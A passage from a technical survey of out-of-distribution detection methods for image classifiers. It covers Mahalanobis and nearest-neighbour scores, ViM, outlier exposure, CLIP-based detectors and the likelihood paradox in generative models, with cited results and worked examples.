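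The subtraction can also remove evidence that an input is foreign. If a foreign input in the simulation had an abnormal value in one of the 1,023 shared features, both distances would rise by about the same amount and the score would barely change. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) reports results for an ImageNet network, ConvNeXtV2-B, that fit this explanation. The relative distance lowered FPR@95 from 30.3% to 28.1% on NINCO, a near-OOD collection, but raised it from 30.4% to 33.2% on texture images.

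The gain also depends on whether the network has been fine-tuned. Ren and colleagues found large gains for pretrained networks, but the plain distance did slightly better (94.4% against 93.1%) after they fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-100. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) likewise reports the largest gains for models pretrained but not fine-tuned on ImageNet.

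Nobody knows in advance which axes are unhelpful and could be dropped. In Ren and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network, the 120 axes with the most variance separated the two datasets and the rest added mostly noise. Janiak and colleagues found nearly the reverse in a transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, where the low-variance axes provided most of the separation. Li and colleagues showed that the best axes also change with the foreign dataset.

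### Normalising the features

The Mahalanobis detector works well on some networks and badly on others that classify just as accurately. Müller and Hein compared two transformers. SwinV2-B classified 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly, but the detector had an FPR@95 of 58.2% on NINCO. When they used a ViT trained with a particular mix of augmentation and regularisation ("augreg"), the detector's FPR@95 fell to 31.3%, although the network's ImageNet accuracy was 84.5%.

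They trace the difference to the length of the feature vectors. In high dimensions, vectors drawn from a Gaussian have nearly the same length. For example, with 1,024 independent features of variance 1, the length is almost always between 30 and 34. The augreg network's features roughly fitted this pattern. SwinV2-B's lengths varied far more, both within and between classes, so a single covariance matrix fitted most classes poorly. Inputs with short feature vectors then got low OOD scores whether or not they were familiar. This explains why the detector often accepts plain black or single-colour images, which activate the network weakly and so have short feature vectors.

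Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length before doing anything else:

ẑ = z / ‖z‖

The means, the covariance and the distances are all computed from the normalised features ẑ, which adds little computation. On SwinV2-B, normalisation reduced FPR@95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. Across 44 ImageNet networks and five out-of-distribution datasets, it reduced the average FPR@95 from 42.5% to 34.9% and improved detection for 41 of the networks. Müller and Hein also ran 17 tests with synthetic images, counting a test as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of the images. With a CLIP-pretrained transformer, normalisation reduced the number of failed tests from 14 to zero.

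Two of the three exceptions were augreg transformers, whose feature lengths were already well-behaved. On the larger one, FPR@95 rose from 21.0% to 23.9%. Normalising discards the length, which may carry useful information in such networks.

Janiak and colleagues therefore divide each feature vector z by ‖z‖^β. Setting β to 0 leaves the features unchanged, and setting it to 1 gives Mahalanobis++. With β = 0.5, vectors of lengths 4 and 100 end up with lengths 2 and 10, so the difference shrinks without disappearing. The best β varied widely between models and datasets. The researchers choose it from ID data alone, using two properties of the training features: how many directions the data locally spreads in, and how quickly the variance within classes falls from one axis to the next. The β chosen this way typically performed better than either 0 or 1.

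*MahaVar* (2026) scores an image by the variance of its distances to the class means as well as by the smallest distance. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in-distribution images tended to be very close to one class mean and far from all the rest, so their distances varied more than those of out-of-distribution images.

Normalised Mahalanobis scores remain among the strongest on hard images. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that belong to none of its classes. Mahalanobis++ or its relative version was the best of 21 detectors on six of eight supervised networks, but even the best combination of network and detector accepted 64.4% of the images as in-distribution.

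### Nearest neighbours

A Gaussian can fit a class's features poorly even after normalisation. Suppose a class has two groups of images, front views and side views, with values of −2 and 2 in some feature. The mean is 0, so the Mahalanobis detector scores an input at 0 as typical, although no training image is near it. A detector that uses the distance to the nearest training images would score the same input as far from the training data.

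Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, built such a detector. It stores the normalised feature vector of every training image, computes the ordinary Euclidean distance from a new input's normalised vector to each of them, and uses the distance to the k-th nearest as the score:

S(x) = ‖ẑ − ẑ_(k)‖

The method doesn't need class labels or a covariance matrix, and it doesn't assume that the classes have a particular shape. Sun and colleagues ran statistical tests on their own network's features and found that no class was Gaussian. They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet.

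The distance from an input's feature vector to its k-th nearest training vector can be used to estimate density. If k of n training vectors lie within a distance r, the density there is roughly proportional to k/(n·r^(m−1)), where m is the number of features, so a large distance means a low density. A threshold on this distance provably makes the same decisions as the optimal classifier based on the estimated densities, if OOD features are spread evenly over the regions where training data is rare. This assumption suits far-OOD data better than near-OOD data, which tends to cluster close to the training classes.

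In the original tests on CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour detector had an average FPR@95 of 29.2%, compared with 37.9% for the Mahalanobis detector and 38.0% for energy. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the figures were 54.7%, 87.4% and 58.4%, although the nearest-neighbour detector's average AUROC was slightly lower than energy's (84.4% against 86.2%). Its ImageNet results also varied widely by test set, as it accepted 10.9% of the texture images but 78.2% of the photographs of places.

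The obvious drawback is storage, since the features of a million training images, at 2,048 per image and four bytes per number, take up about 8 gigabytes. Speed was less of a problem, because an efficient search library kept the total time per image at 10.3 milliseconds, compared with 7.0 for the softmax baseline and 35.8 for the Mahalanobis detector. Keeping a random 1% of the training images and reducing k to 10 removed most of the storage and the extra time without making detection worse.

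The detector fails without normalisation. In a network trained to place images of the same class close together, normalising the feature vectors lowered FPR@95 by 61 points. ID images had longer feature vectors than OOD images, so two ID images could be far apart just because their vectors were long. The detector probably also handles rare classes poorly. If a class has fewer than k training images, the k-th nearest neighbour has to come from another class, so even a typical member of the rare class may look OOD.

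Part of the advantage that Sun and colleagues found for nearest neighbours in 2022 probably came from comparing nearest neighbours on normalised features with a Gaussian on unnormalised ones. They take their results as a case for dropping the Gaussian assumption, but in Müller and Hein's later comparison of 44 networks, nearest neighbours had an average FPR@95 of 48.9%, worse than both the original Mahalanobis detector (42.5%) and the normalised one (34.9%).

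### ViM

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combined a distance with the logits. ViM (virtual-logit matching) needs the input's features, its logits and a sample of training features:

1. Find the D directions in which the training features extend furthest. These span the main subspace.
2. Split the input's feature vector into a part inside the subspace and a part perpendicular to it. The length of the perpendicular part is the residual, R.
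3. Multiply R by a constant α to get a "virtual logit" for an extra class that stands for foreign inputs. The constant makes the average virtual logit on training images equal to their average top logit.
4. Apply the softmax to all the logits, including the virtual one, and take the probability of the extra class as the score.

Suppose training images have an average residual of 2 and an average top logit of 10, so that α is 5. Two images have the same logits of 10, 4 and 1, so any score based on logits alone is the same for both. If the first has a residual of 2, its virtual logit is 10 and the extra class gets a probability of 50%. If the second has a residual of 3, its virtual logit is 15 and the probability is 99.3%. The 50% for a typical familiar image is not a problem, because the threshold is set using the scores of ID images.

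ViM ranks inputs in the same order as a simple sum of the scaled residual and the energy score:

αR + E(x)

Calculating the residual takes about as much computation as the network's final layer and doesn't require separate distances to a thousand class means. With BiT, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, ViM had an average AUROC of 90.9% over four out-of-distribution datasets, compared with 84.1% for the residual alone, 78.5% for energy alone and 86.6% for the Mahalanobis detector. With a pretrained vision transformer, ViM was barely ahead of Mahalanobis (96.2% against 96.0%).

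ViM helps less when out-of-distribution inputs stay close to the main subspace. With BiT, photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist had an average residual of 4.65, compared with 8.16 for textures. ViM's AUROC was 98.9% on the textures but 89.3% on iNaturalist, where ReAct reached 91.5%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. It seems hard to avoid, because similar species differ in features that the network already uses.

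### Combining several layers

Early layers of a network respond to edges, colours and textures, and later layers respond to objects. A change of scanner or lighting may therefore show up more clearly in the early layers. In 2018, Lee and colleagues used a weighted sum of distances from several layers, but they set the weights by training a small classifier with examples of out-of-distribution data.

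Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) show in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* that layer weights depend heavily on the examples used to tune them. Tuning on some medical images favoured early layers, while tuning on ImageNet favoured later ones. The weighted detector had an average AUROC of 98.4% on three medical tasks but 54.4% on ImageNet, which is close to chance. Wang and colleagues had seen a similar drop to 56% with BiT when they included earlier layers.

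*Mysteries of the Deep* (2025), which studies classifiers not trained on the classes they have to recognise, found that using a single intermediate layer instead of the last one gave at best small and inconsistent improvements. It then combined scores from several layers, always including the last.

Adding separate scores for each layer ignores how the layers vary together. Suppose two layers have one feature each, both with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and a correlation of 0.9 among training images. The inputs (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) both have a squared distance of 2.25 at each layer, so both score 4.5 in total. The squared Mahalanobis distance computed on the two features together is 2.4 for the first input and 45 for the second, because training images almost never have such opposite values.

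*MM++* (Hossain, Bhuian and colleagues, 2026) joins the features of several layers into one long vector and computes a single Mahalanobis distance. To choose the layers, it normalises each layer's features and measures how evenly their variance is spread over the axes. It selects the layers where this evenness, relative to the number of features, drops most sharply, on the theory that the network is compressing the image into class information there. It also includes the last layer. The covariance matrix grows with the square of the vector's length, and estimating it becomes unreliable when there are few images per feature. *MM++* therefore blends the estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix, in a proportion calculated from the training data.

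Krumpl and colleagues' method, PRISM, takes features from fixed points along the network, normalises and joins them, and uses ID data to find a 512-dimensional main subspace, an idea taken from ViM. The score is the Mahalanobis distance inside the subspace multiplied by the squared residual outside it. For batches of at least 16 images, PRISM added less than 1% to the running time.

PRISM's average AUROC over natural, medical and industrial images was 93.9%, against 89.1% for Mahalanobis++. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the two methods scored 90.0% and 89.9%, and nearly all of the improvement came from other datasets. Multiplying the two parts is risky because an input with a residual near zero gets a low score however far it is from every class mean. Krumpl and colleagues report that adding the parts worked slightly worse overall. On the medical images, the residual alone reached 95.7%,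 compared with 94.9% for the product.

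## How training and pretraining change detection

The detectors described so far use the features and logits that ordinary training produces. Changing the training can make those features better or worse for detection.

### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure shows the classifier foreign images during training and teaches it to be unsure about them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced the method in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018). The loss adds an outlier term to the usual classification term:

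L = average over ID images of [−log p_y] + α · average over outliers of [−(log p_1 + … + log p_K)/K]

Here p_y is the probability of the correct class, and α sets the weight of the outlier term. That term is smallest when all K classes get the same probability. With three classes, an outlier with probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7% contributes 2.40, while one with 33.3% for each class contributes 1.10. Training therefore makes an outlier's logits more similar, which lowers its maximum softmax probability.

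The training outliers must not belong to classes later used as test data, or the test becomes trivial. For classifiers of small images, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich used 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge collection of images from the web. They also offer a cleaned set of 300,000 images in their code repository, *outlier exposure*, which excludes classes found in CIFAR or two scene collections. They found that variety among the outliers matters, and that random noise and computer-generated images work less well than real pictures.

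Zhang and colleagues built their outlier set for CIFAR by taking 800 ImageNet classes and removing 203 related to CIFAR classes, which left 597. For ImageNet-200, a subset of 200 ImageNet classes, they used the other 800 classes as outliers. The table compares AUROC after outlier exposure with the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability after ordinary training.

| Training classes | Test data | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure |
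|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near-OOD | 88.0% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | far-OOD | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | near-OOD | 80.3% | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | far-OOD | 77.8% | 81.4% |
| ImageNet-200 | near-OOD | 83.3% | 84.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | far-OOD | 90.1% | 89.0% |

The training outliers resemble TinyImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets, which makes the eight-point gain on CIFAR-100 less impressive. On far-OOD data, the relative Mahalanobis distance did better (82.9%) without using any outliers. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell by about half a point in all three cases.

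Li and colleagues found a much larger drop in accuracy under covariate shift, where the appearance of images changes but their labels are still correct. They trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one in the ordinary way and one with the same 597 classes as outliers. Outlier exposure cut accuracy on the shifted images by over 10%. They argue that the outlier term trains the network to be uncertain over a wide range of images. That range may include a blurred photo of a dog, and when the probabilities are nearly equal, a small disturbance can change the top class. Outlier exposure also failed to improve the detection of handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers.

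This seems a poor trade for a system that meets new lighting or new equipment every week, unless unknown classes are the greater danger.

### An added "unknown" class

A classifier can also have an extra class for outliers, so that a cat-or-dog classifier chooses between "cat", "dog" and "unknown". Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich found that this worked less well than training the network to make uncertain predictions on outliers.

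Li and colleagues tested the idea by training a ResNet-18 on two ordinary classes, keyboard and porcupine, and an unknown class made up of pictures of cups and skyscrapers. The network then classified bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers. It had learned what cups and skyscrapers look like, but nothing in its training led it to put every other object in the same class.

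A few training outliers are enough to improve detection when they come from the same classes as the later foreign inputs. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) trained a new final layer on a large pretrained network, with the CIFAR-100 classes as familiar and the CIFAR-10 classes as outliers. They scored each input by the total probability the network gave to the familiar classes. Training with one image from each of the ten outlier classes raised AUROC from 96.2% to 98.7%, and ten images from each raised it to 99.5%. This could help a team that keeps meeting the same foreign objects and can add them to the training data, but it doesn't help with objects that nobody has anticipated.

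### Synthetic outliers and logit normalisation

Some methods generate outliers instead of collecting them. During training, VOS (virtual outlier synthesis) fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, samples points from its low-density outer region, and trains the network to separate them from real features. These artificial points lie close to the training classes, where outliers are hardest to detect.

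In Zhang and colleagues' tests, VOS made almost no difference. Its near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 87.7%, compared with 87.6% for the energy score after ordinary training, and the two were level on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. NPOS, a later method that generates outliers without assuming Gaussian classes, reached 94.5% on far-OOD data for ImageNet-200, compared with 93.9% for ASH. On near-OOD data it reached 79.4%, four points below the score for maximum softmax probability.

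Logit normalisation (LogitNorm) changes the training loss and needs no outliers. Once a network classifies a training image correctly, scaling up all the logits reduces the ordinary loss further. Doubling logits of 2, 1 and 0 raises the top probability from 66.5% to 86.7% without changing the order of the classes. Training therefore encourages large logits and high confidence, which can carry over to out-of-distribution images. LogitNorm divides the logit vector by its length before computing the loss, so scaling up the logits no longer reduces the loss.

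On CIFAR-10, LogitNorm reached a near-OOD AUROC of 92.3% and a far-OOD AUROC of 96.7%, compared with 88.0% and 90.7% for the maximum softmax probability after ordinary training. On ImageNet, it raised far-OOD AUROC from 85.2% to 91.5% but lowered near-OOD AUROC from 76.0% to 74.6%. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that training methods often beat post-hoc detectors on the CIFAR datasets but generally did not on ImageNet. They suggest that the more complicated training may need larger networks or more time.

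### Ensembles and disagreement

A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The networks tend to agree on inputs that resemble the training data, because they were all trained to match the same labels. On other inputs their predictions can differ, so disagreement may signal an unfamiliar input.

Entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread. It allows one to separate disagreement from uncertainty that all the networks share:

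entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement

Suppose two networks each give an image 50% "cat" and 50% "dog". Their averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.69, and none of it comes from disagreement. For a second image, one network is certain of "cat" and the other is certain of "dog". The average and its entropy are the same, but now all of the entropy comes from disagreement. The first image may be a blurred pet, while the training data didn't determine the answer for the second. The maximum softmax probability of the averaged prediction is 50% for both images.

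Ensembles may also reduce the false confidence that Hein and colleagues proved occurs in ReLU networks, since different networks may be certain of different classes.

Li and colleagues object that an ensemble's networks disagree about which training class is correct, not about whether the input belongs to any of them. Several cat-or-dog classifiers could all call an airplane a dog for the same reason. Disagreement also tends to shrink as the training set grows. An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation as one.

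### Does a more accurate classifier detect better?

Earlier studies found that more accurate classifiers also tended to be better at detection, but most of these studies compared networks with different architectures or training data. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) kept both fixed, running 21 post-hoc detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different methods.

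The networks included the original ResNet-50 and others trained with adversarial images, altered or blended images, contrastive learning (which teaches a network to match different views of the same picture) or improved training schedules. None had been optimised for detection. The eight test sets were two near-OOD sets, three far-OOD sets, two sets of small greyscale images (digits and clothing), and one set of synthetic images that imitate problems such as sensor failures.

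Detection improved with accuracy among networks up to 76.2% accuracy, the level of the original ResNet-50. The rank correlation was 0.38, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. Among more accurate networks, the correlation was −0.08. Over all the networks it was 0.04, which shows neither the rise nor the slight decline.

The decline is statistically significant but very small. It suggests that further gains in accuracy do not generally improve detection, but it is weaker evidence that they do much harm. The rise also has another possible explanation. Most of the networks less accurate than the original had undergone adversarial training, which lowers accuracy and also narrows the gaps between logits. The narrower gaps, rather than the lower accuracy itself, may have made detection worse.

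Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline to training methods that regularise the network heavily, such as MixUp, which blends two images and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. These methods compress the features and leave fewer of them active. They also narrow the range of the maximum logit, so the scores of ID and OOD images overlap more. Labels such as "70% dog, 30% cat" may discourage the large logits that many detectors rely on.

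The decline was pronounced for SCALE and ReAct, which depend on particular activation patterns. It was negligible for GRAM, which compares correlations between features at several layers with those in the training data, and one detector that uses the softmax probabilities showed no decline.

Krumpl and colleagues also checked whether detectors merely separate correctly classified images from everything else. The table gives average AUROCs for three detectors.

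| Detector | Correctly classified ID vs OOD | Misclassified ID vs OOD | Correctly classified vs misclassified ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 90.7% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 89.1% | 84.0% | 63.2% |
| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% | 50.0% |

The maximum softmax probability often flags misclassified in-distribution images as out-of-distribution, so it works better when the network is more accurate. This is consistent with its steep improvement with accuracy among networks less accurate than the original ResNet-50. GRAM scores do not depend on whether the classifier was right, so GRAM is useless for finding the classifier's mistakes but steadier at detecting out-of-distribution images.

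The choices of network and detector have to be considered together. The category of OOD data accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the pairing of network and detector accounted for 21%, more than the network or the detector alone. Without the near-OOD data, on which all the detectors did poorly, the pairing's share rose to 33%.

Zhang and colleagues found that training on ImageNet-200 with RegMixup, a variant of MixUp, raised classification accuracy from 86.4% to 87.3%. It also raised the near-OOD AUROC of the maximum softmax probability from 83.3% to 84.1% but lowered that of ASH from 82.4% to 79.4%. On the full ImageNet, AugMix, which combines several distorted versions of one picture and keeps its label, raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC from 78.2% to 82.2%. More elaborate training can therefore help a detector, but the gain may disappear with a different detector or training method.

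SCALE had the best average rank over the 56 networks (5.2 out of 21), followed by GRAM (6.5). But SCALE, ASH and ReAct performed at or near their best on the original ResNet-50, which researchers usually use to develop and test detectors. Krumpl and colleagues therefore regard these three as specialists. The team recommends the leading benchmark methods for networks with standard training, and steadier methods such as nearest neighbours, GRAM and relative Mahalanobis for heavily regularised networks.

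GRAM's high rank warrants some caution. On an original ResNet-50, Zhang and colleagues measured AUROCs of only 61.7% for near-OOD data and 79.7% for far-OOD data, both lower than those of the maximum softmax probability. The later study includes greyscale and synthetic images, which may favour GRAM, but it is unclear whether they explain the whole difference. The main experiment covers only one architecture, although a smaller test on vision transformers supported its main findings.

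### What broad pretraining adds

Pretraining on a much larger and more varied dataset gives a network features that its final task does not require. Training only on CIFAR-100 does little to teach a network the features that distinguish an automobile from the dataset's own vehicle classes, but a network pretrained on thousands of other classes may already have them.

In 2021, the best AUROC for separating CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 was about 85%. Fort and colleagues fine-tuned vision transformers on CIFAR-100 after pretraining on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes. The best model reached 96.2% using the Mahalanobis distance. They also scored about 96% by eye, although they only had to remember the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

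The improvement depended on more than pretraining. After pretraining on the same data, the convolutional network BiT reached only 81.7% in its smaller version and 90.1% in its larger one. Architecture alone doesn't explain the improvement either, since transformers trained only on ImageNet had no clear advantage over ResNets in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Labels also mattered, as a transformer pretrained without them reached 88.8%, compared with 93.1% for one pretrained with labels and fine-tuned to about the same accuracy.

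Later models have reduced the need for labels. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of DINOv2, a large model pretrained on images alone. This classifier outperformed an ordinary supervised network of similar size in every detection test they ran.

### Matching images to names

OpenAI's CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and training brings each image's vector close to the vector of its text. To classify an image, a user writes a phrase for each class, such as "this is a photo of a cat", and picks the phrase whose vector is most similar to the image's. This takes no further training, even for a new set of classes.

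Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, turned this into a detector called MCM (maximum concept matching). If s_k is the cosine similarity between the picture and the name of class k, the score is

S(x) = −max_k exp(s_k/τ) / (exp(s_1/τ) + … + exp(s_K/τ))

MCM is the maximum softmax probability computed from similarities instead of logits, with a temperature τ that is usually 1. The softmax often hurts detection in ordinary classifiers but helps in CLIP. The similarities are so close together that the top probability is roughly exp(s_max − s_avg)/K, where s_avg is the average similarity. MCM therefore ranks pictures by how far the best name's similarity exceeds the average.

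Suppose a familiar picture has a top similarity of 0.30 and an average of 0.15, while a foreign one has 0.31 and 0.22. The top similarity alone would rank the foreign picture as more familiar. But the top similarity exceeds the average by 0.15 for the familiar picture and only 0.09 for the foreign one, so MCM ranks them correctly. On ImageNet, adding the softmax reduced average FPR@95 from 69.1% to 42.7%.

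MCM does best when the list of classes is short or specialised. It accepted 0.08% of OOD images on average when the ID classes were car models, but 32.6% when they were 100 ImageNet classes. It also separated some similar classes well. With ten ImageNet classes as ID data and 20 related ones as OOD data (wolves against dogs, for instance), its FPR@95 was 5.0%, compared with 78.3% for the Mahalanobis distance on CLIP's image features.

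On the full ImageNet, a larger CLIP model lowered MCM's FPR@95 to 38.2%. Training a linear classifier on the same model's image features still helped, giving an FPR@95 of 29.4% with the energy score.

### Adding names for foreign things

MCM uses only the names of the ID classes. Fort and colleagues had already shown how much the names of foreign classes can improve detection. Using CLIP to separate CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10, they raised AUROC from 69.5% to 94.7% by including the ten CIFAR-10 names. For photographs of house numbers, adding the single word "number" raised it from 93.1% to 99.7%. Ming and colleagues object that users rarely know the names of the foreign classes in advance.

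Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, instead took the names from WordNet, a database of English words. Their method, NegLabel, starts with tens of thousands of WordNet nouns and adjectives and computes the distance between each word's vector and that of every ID name. It then ranks the words by the 5th percentile of each word's distances, which measures how far the word is from the nearest ID names while ignoring a few unusual ones. The 10,000 most distant words become the negative names.

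For a new picture, let P be the sum of exp(s/τ) over the ID names and N the same sum over the negative names. With the sign reversed, the NegLabel score is

S(x) = −P / (P + N)

P/(P + N) is the share of the picture's total similarity that comes from ID names. Because P sums over all the ID names, confusion between two ID classes, such as husky and malamute, doesn't make a picture look OOD. With many negative names, an ID picture may match one by chance, so the method divides the negative names into groups and averages the groups' scores.

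Jiang and colleagues justify the large number of negative names with a simple model. Suppose an ID picture matches each name with a probability of 1% and an OOD picture with a probability of 2%, independently. With 100 names, the expected numbers of matches are 1 and 2, so the ID picture often gets more matches by chance. With 10,000 names, the expected numbers are 100 and 200, with standard deviations of about 10 and 14, so the two distributions hardly overlap. The benefit of adding names has a limit, because real names are not independent and a longer list eventually includes words closer to the ID classes.

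On an ImageNet benchmark, NegLabel had an AUROC of 94.2% and an FPR@95 of 25.4%, better than either of MCM's results. But it has a weakness with near-OOD data because it excludes negative names that are too close to ID names. Suppose "dog" is an ID name and the detector is given a picture of a wolf. NegLabel would probably have excluded "wolf" for being too close to "dog". If the picture has a similarity of 0.27 to "dog" and 0.15 to "violin", the closest negative name, then at a temperature of 0.01 almost all of the total falls on "dog", and the detector accepts the picture as ID. If "wolf" were a negative name with a similarity of 0.30, the share on "dog" would fall to about 5%.

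Rozumnyi and colleagues found on their hard ImageNet images that the choice of negative names can matter more than the formula. Some newer methods ask a large language model for suitable names. *NegAS* (2026) applies this idea to object detection, where a model must locate objects as well as name them.

### What is foreign to a model trained on the web?

Ming and colleagues define OOD by the current task, so a picture is OOD if it belongs to none of the listed classes, regardless of what was in the pretraining data. This suits a user who wants to sort cars by model and reject everything else. But CLIP's 400 million training pictures almost certainly include many plants, buildings and textures. It can reject a plant because it recognises it as a plant, so a good test result doesn't show that it can detect kinds of picture that were missing from its training data.

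Zhang and colleagues' formal definition of OOD compares a distribution with the training distribution. If CLIP's pretraining data counted as training data, few ordinary photographs would be OOD for it under this definition. Fort and colleagues' result on CIFAR has the same problem, since the pretraining data, ImageNet-21k, also contains cats, dogs and trucks. Krumpl and colleagues avoided the problem by using only networks trained on ImageNet.

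Detection is harder for inputs that were also missing from the pretraining data, such as a newly invented device or an unusual kind of medical scan. A negative name helps only if the text encoder represents its meaning accurately and the image encoder places the picture near the name's embedding.

Fort and colleagues pretrained a transformer on unlabelled bacterial DNA and fine-tuned it to recognise ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011. The out-of-distribution test data came from 60 classes discovered after 2016, none of which were included in pretraining. Detection with the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 77.5%, compared with 64.8% for an earlier convolutional network. Pretraining may help even with classes it didn't cover, although the change in architecture could also explain some of the gain. The AUROC was still far below the 96% reached on CIFAR.

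## Likelihood from generative models and why it misleads

Most of the detectors described so far depend on a classifier or on a list of class names. A generative model needs neither, because it learns p(x), the probability density of the training inputs themselves. The obvious OOD score is then the negative log-likelihood, which is high for improbable inputs:

S(x) = −log p(x)

Christopher Bishop proposed a detector of this kind in 1994. It long seemed impractical for images, which have thousands of dimensions, but by 2018 several kinds of neural network could model the density of small images. An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the pixels before it and multiplies the predicted probabilities. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a short vector, reconstructs it, and gives a lower bound on its likelihood. A normalizing flow gives the likelihood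 exactly. It is an invertible function f that turns an image into a vector z = f(x), which should look like a sample from a standard Gaussian:

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term is the log density of z under the Gaussian. The second, the volume term, measures how much f stretches the space around x.

### Simple images score higher than the training data

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested all three kinds of model. They trained Glow, a flow, on CIFAR-10 and compared unseen CIFAR-10 images with photographs of house numbers (SVHN). They also trained it on FashionMNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothes, and compared unseen images from that dataset with the handwritten digits of MNIST. The table gives likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number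 of pixel values, so a lower number means a higher likelihood.

| Glow trained on | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST digits | 1.833 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits. A model trained only on CIFAR-10 therefore assigned a typical house-number image a density about 2^3300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image.

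PixelCNN and the VAE had the same problem on both pairs. A Glow trained on the celebrity photographs in CelebA gave house numbers a higher likelihood than faces, and one trained on ImageNet gave house numbers and both CIFAR datasets a higher likelihood than ImageNet images. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glows made almost no difference. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model.

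The failure occurs in only one direction, since a Glow trained on house numbers correctly gives CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports the same asymmetry in a different flow, ResFlow, with an AUROC of 2.6% when it was trained on CIFAR-10 and 99.7% when it was trained on house numbers. Reversing the score would fix the first case but ruin the second, and someone deploying the detector doesn't know which case to expect.

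### Foreign data with less variance

Nalisnick and colleagues traced the problem partly to the variance of the pixels. Suppose a model has learned its training data perfectly, and the data follow a standard Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in every dimension. The log density of a value x in one dimension is

log p(x) = −½ log 2π − x²/2

The average of x² is 1 for the training data, so the second term averages −0.5. For foreign data with the same mean and a variance of 0.25, it averages −0.125. The foreign data therefore score 0.375 nats higher per dimension (a nat is the unit of the natural logarithm, about 1.44 bits), or 1,152 nats higher over 3,072 dimensions. Foreign data with the same mean score higher than the training data only if their variance is lower. With a variance of 4, they would score 1.5 nats lower per dimension.

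CIFAR-10 and the house numbers have similar average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less. Summed over pixel positions, their variances in the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, compared with 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. Nalisnick and colleagues used a quadratic approximation of the log-likelihood to show that, for flows whose volume term is the same for every image, the predicted log-likelihood advantage of the house numbers is a weighted sum of the three differences in variance. The weights depend on the trained network but are never negative, so the sign of the prediction doesn't depend on the training. They also found that moving all the pixels of an image towards mid-grey, which shrinks the variance, raised its likelihood, as the argument implies.

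The quadratic approximation is exact for a Gaussian, and the same failure occurs with a Gaussian, without a neural network. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, fitted a multivariate Gaussian to the pixels of CIFAR-10 and got an AUROC of 2% against images of house numbers.

The quadratic approximation treats the training data as one broad cloud, but real datasets have clusters. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, argue that a flow or VAE whose latent distribution is a single Gaussian has trouble representing separate clusters and tends to leave high density in the gaps between them. They trained a flow on two-dimensional data with two clusters and tested it on points between the clusters. The average log-likelihood was −3.25 for the training data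 and not much lower, −4.87, for the points between the clusters. With a two-peaked latent distribution, the log-likelihood of the points between the clusters fell to −40.11.

The change also helped with images. When the training data were pictures of trousers and sneakers, giving Glow one peak for each raised the average negative log-likelihood of handwritten digits from 1,372 to 2,680. But the experimenters had to assign every training image to a peak in advance, and they used only small parts of each dataset because the full sets would need many peaks. Gaps between clusters can't fully explain the problem either, because digits still had a high likelihood when Kamoi and Kobayashi trained a single-peaked model on trousers alone.

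### Where samples actually fall

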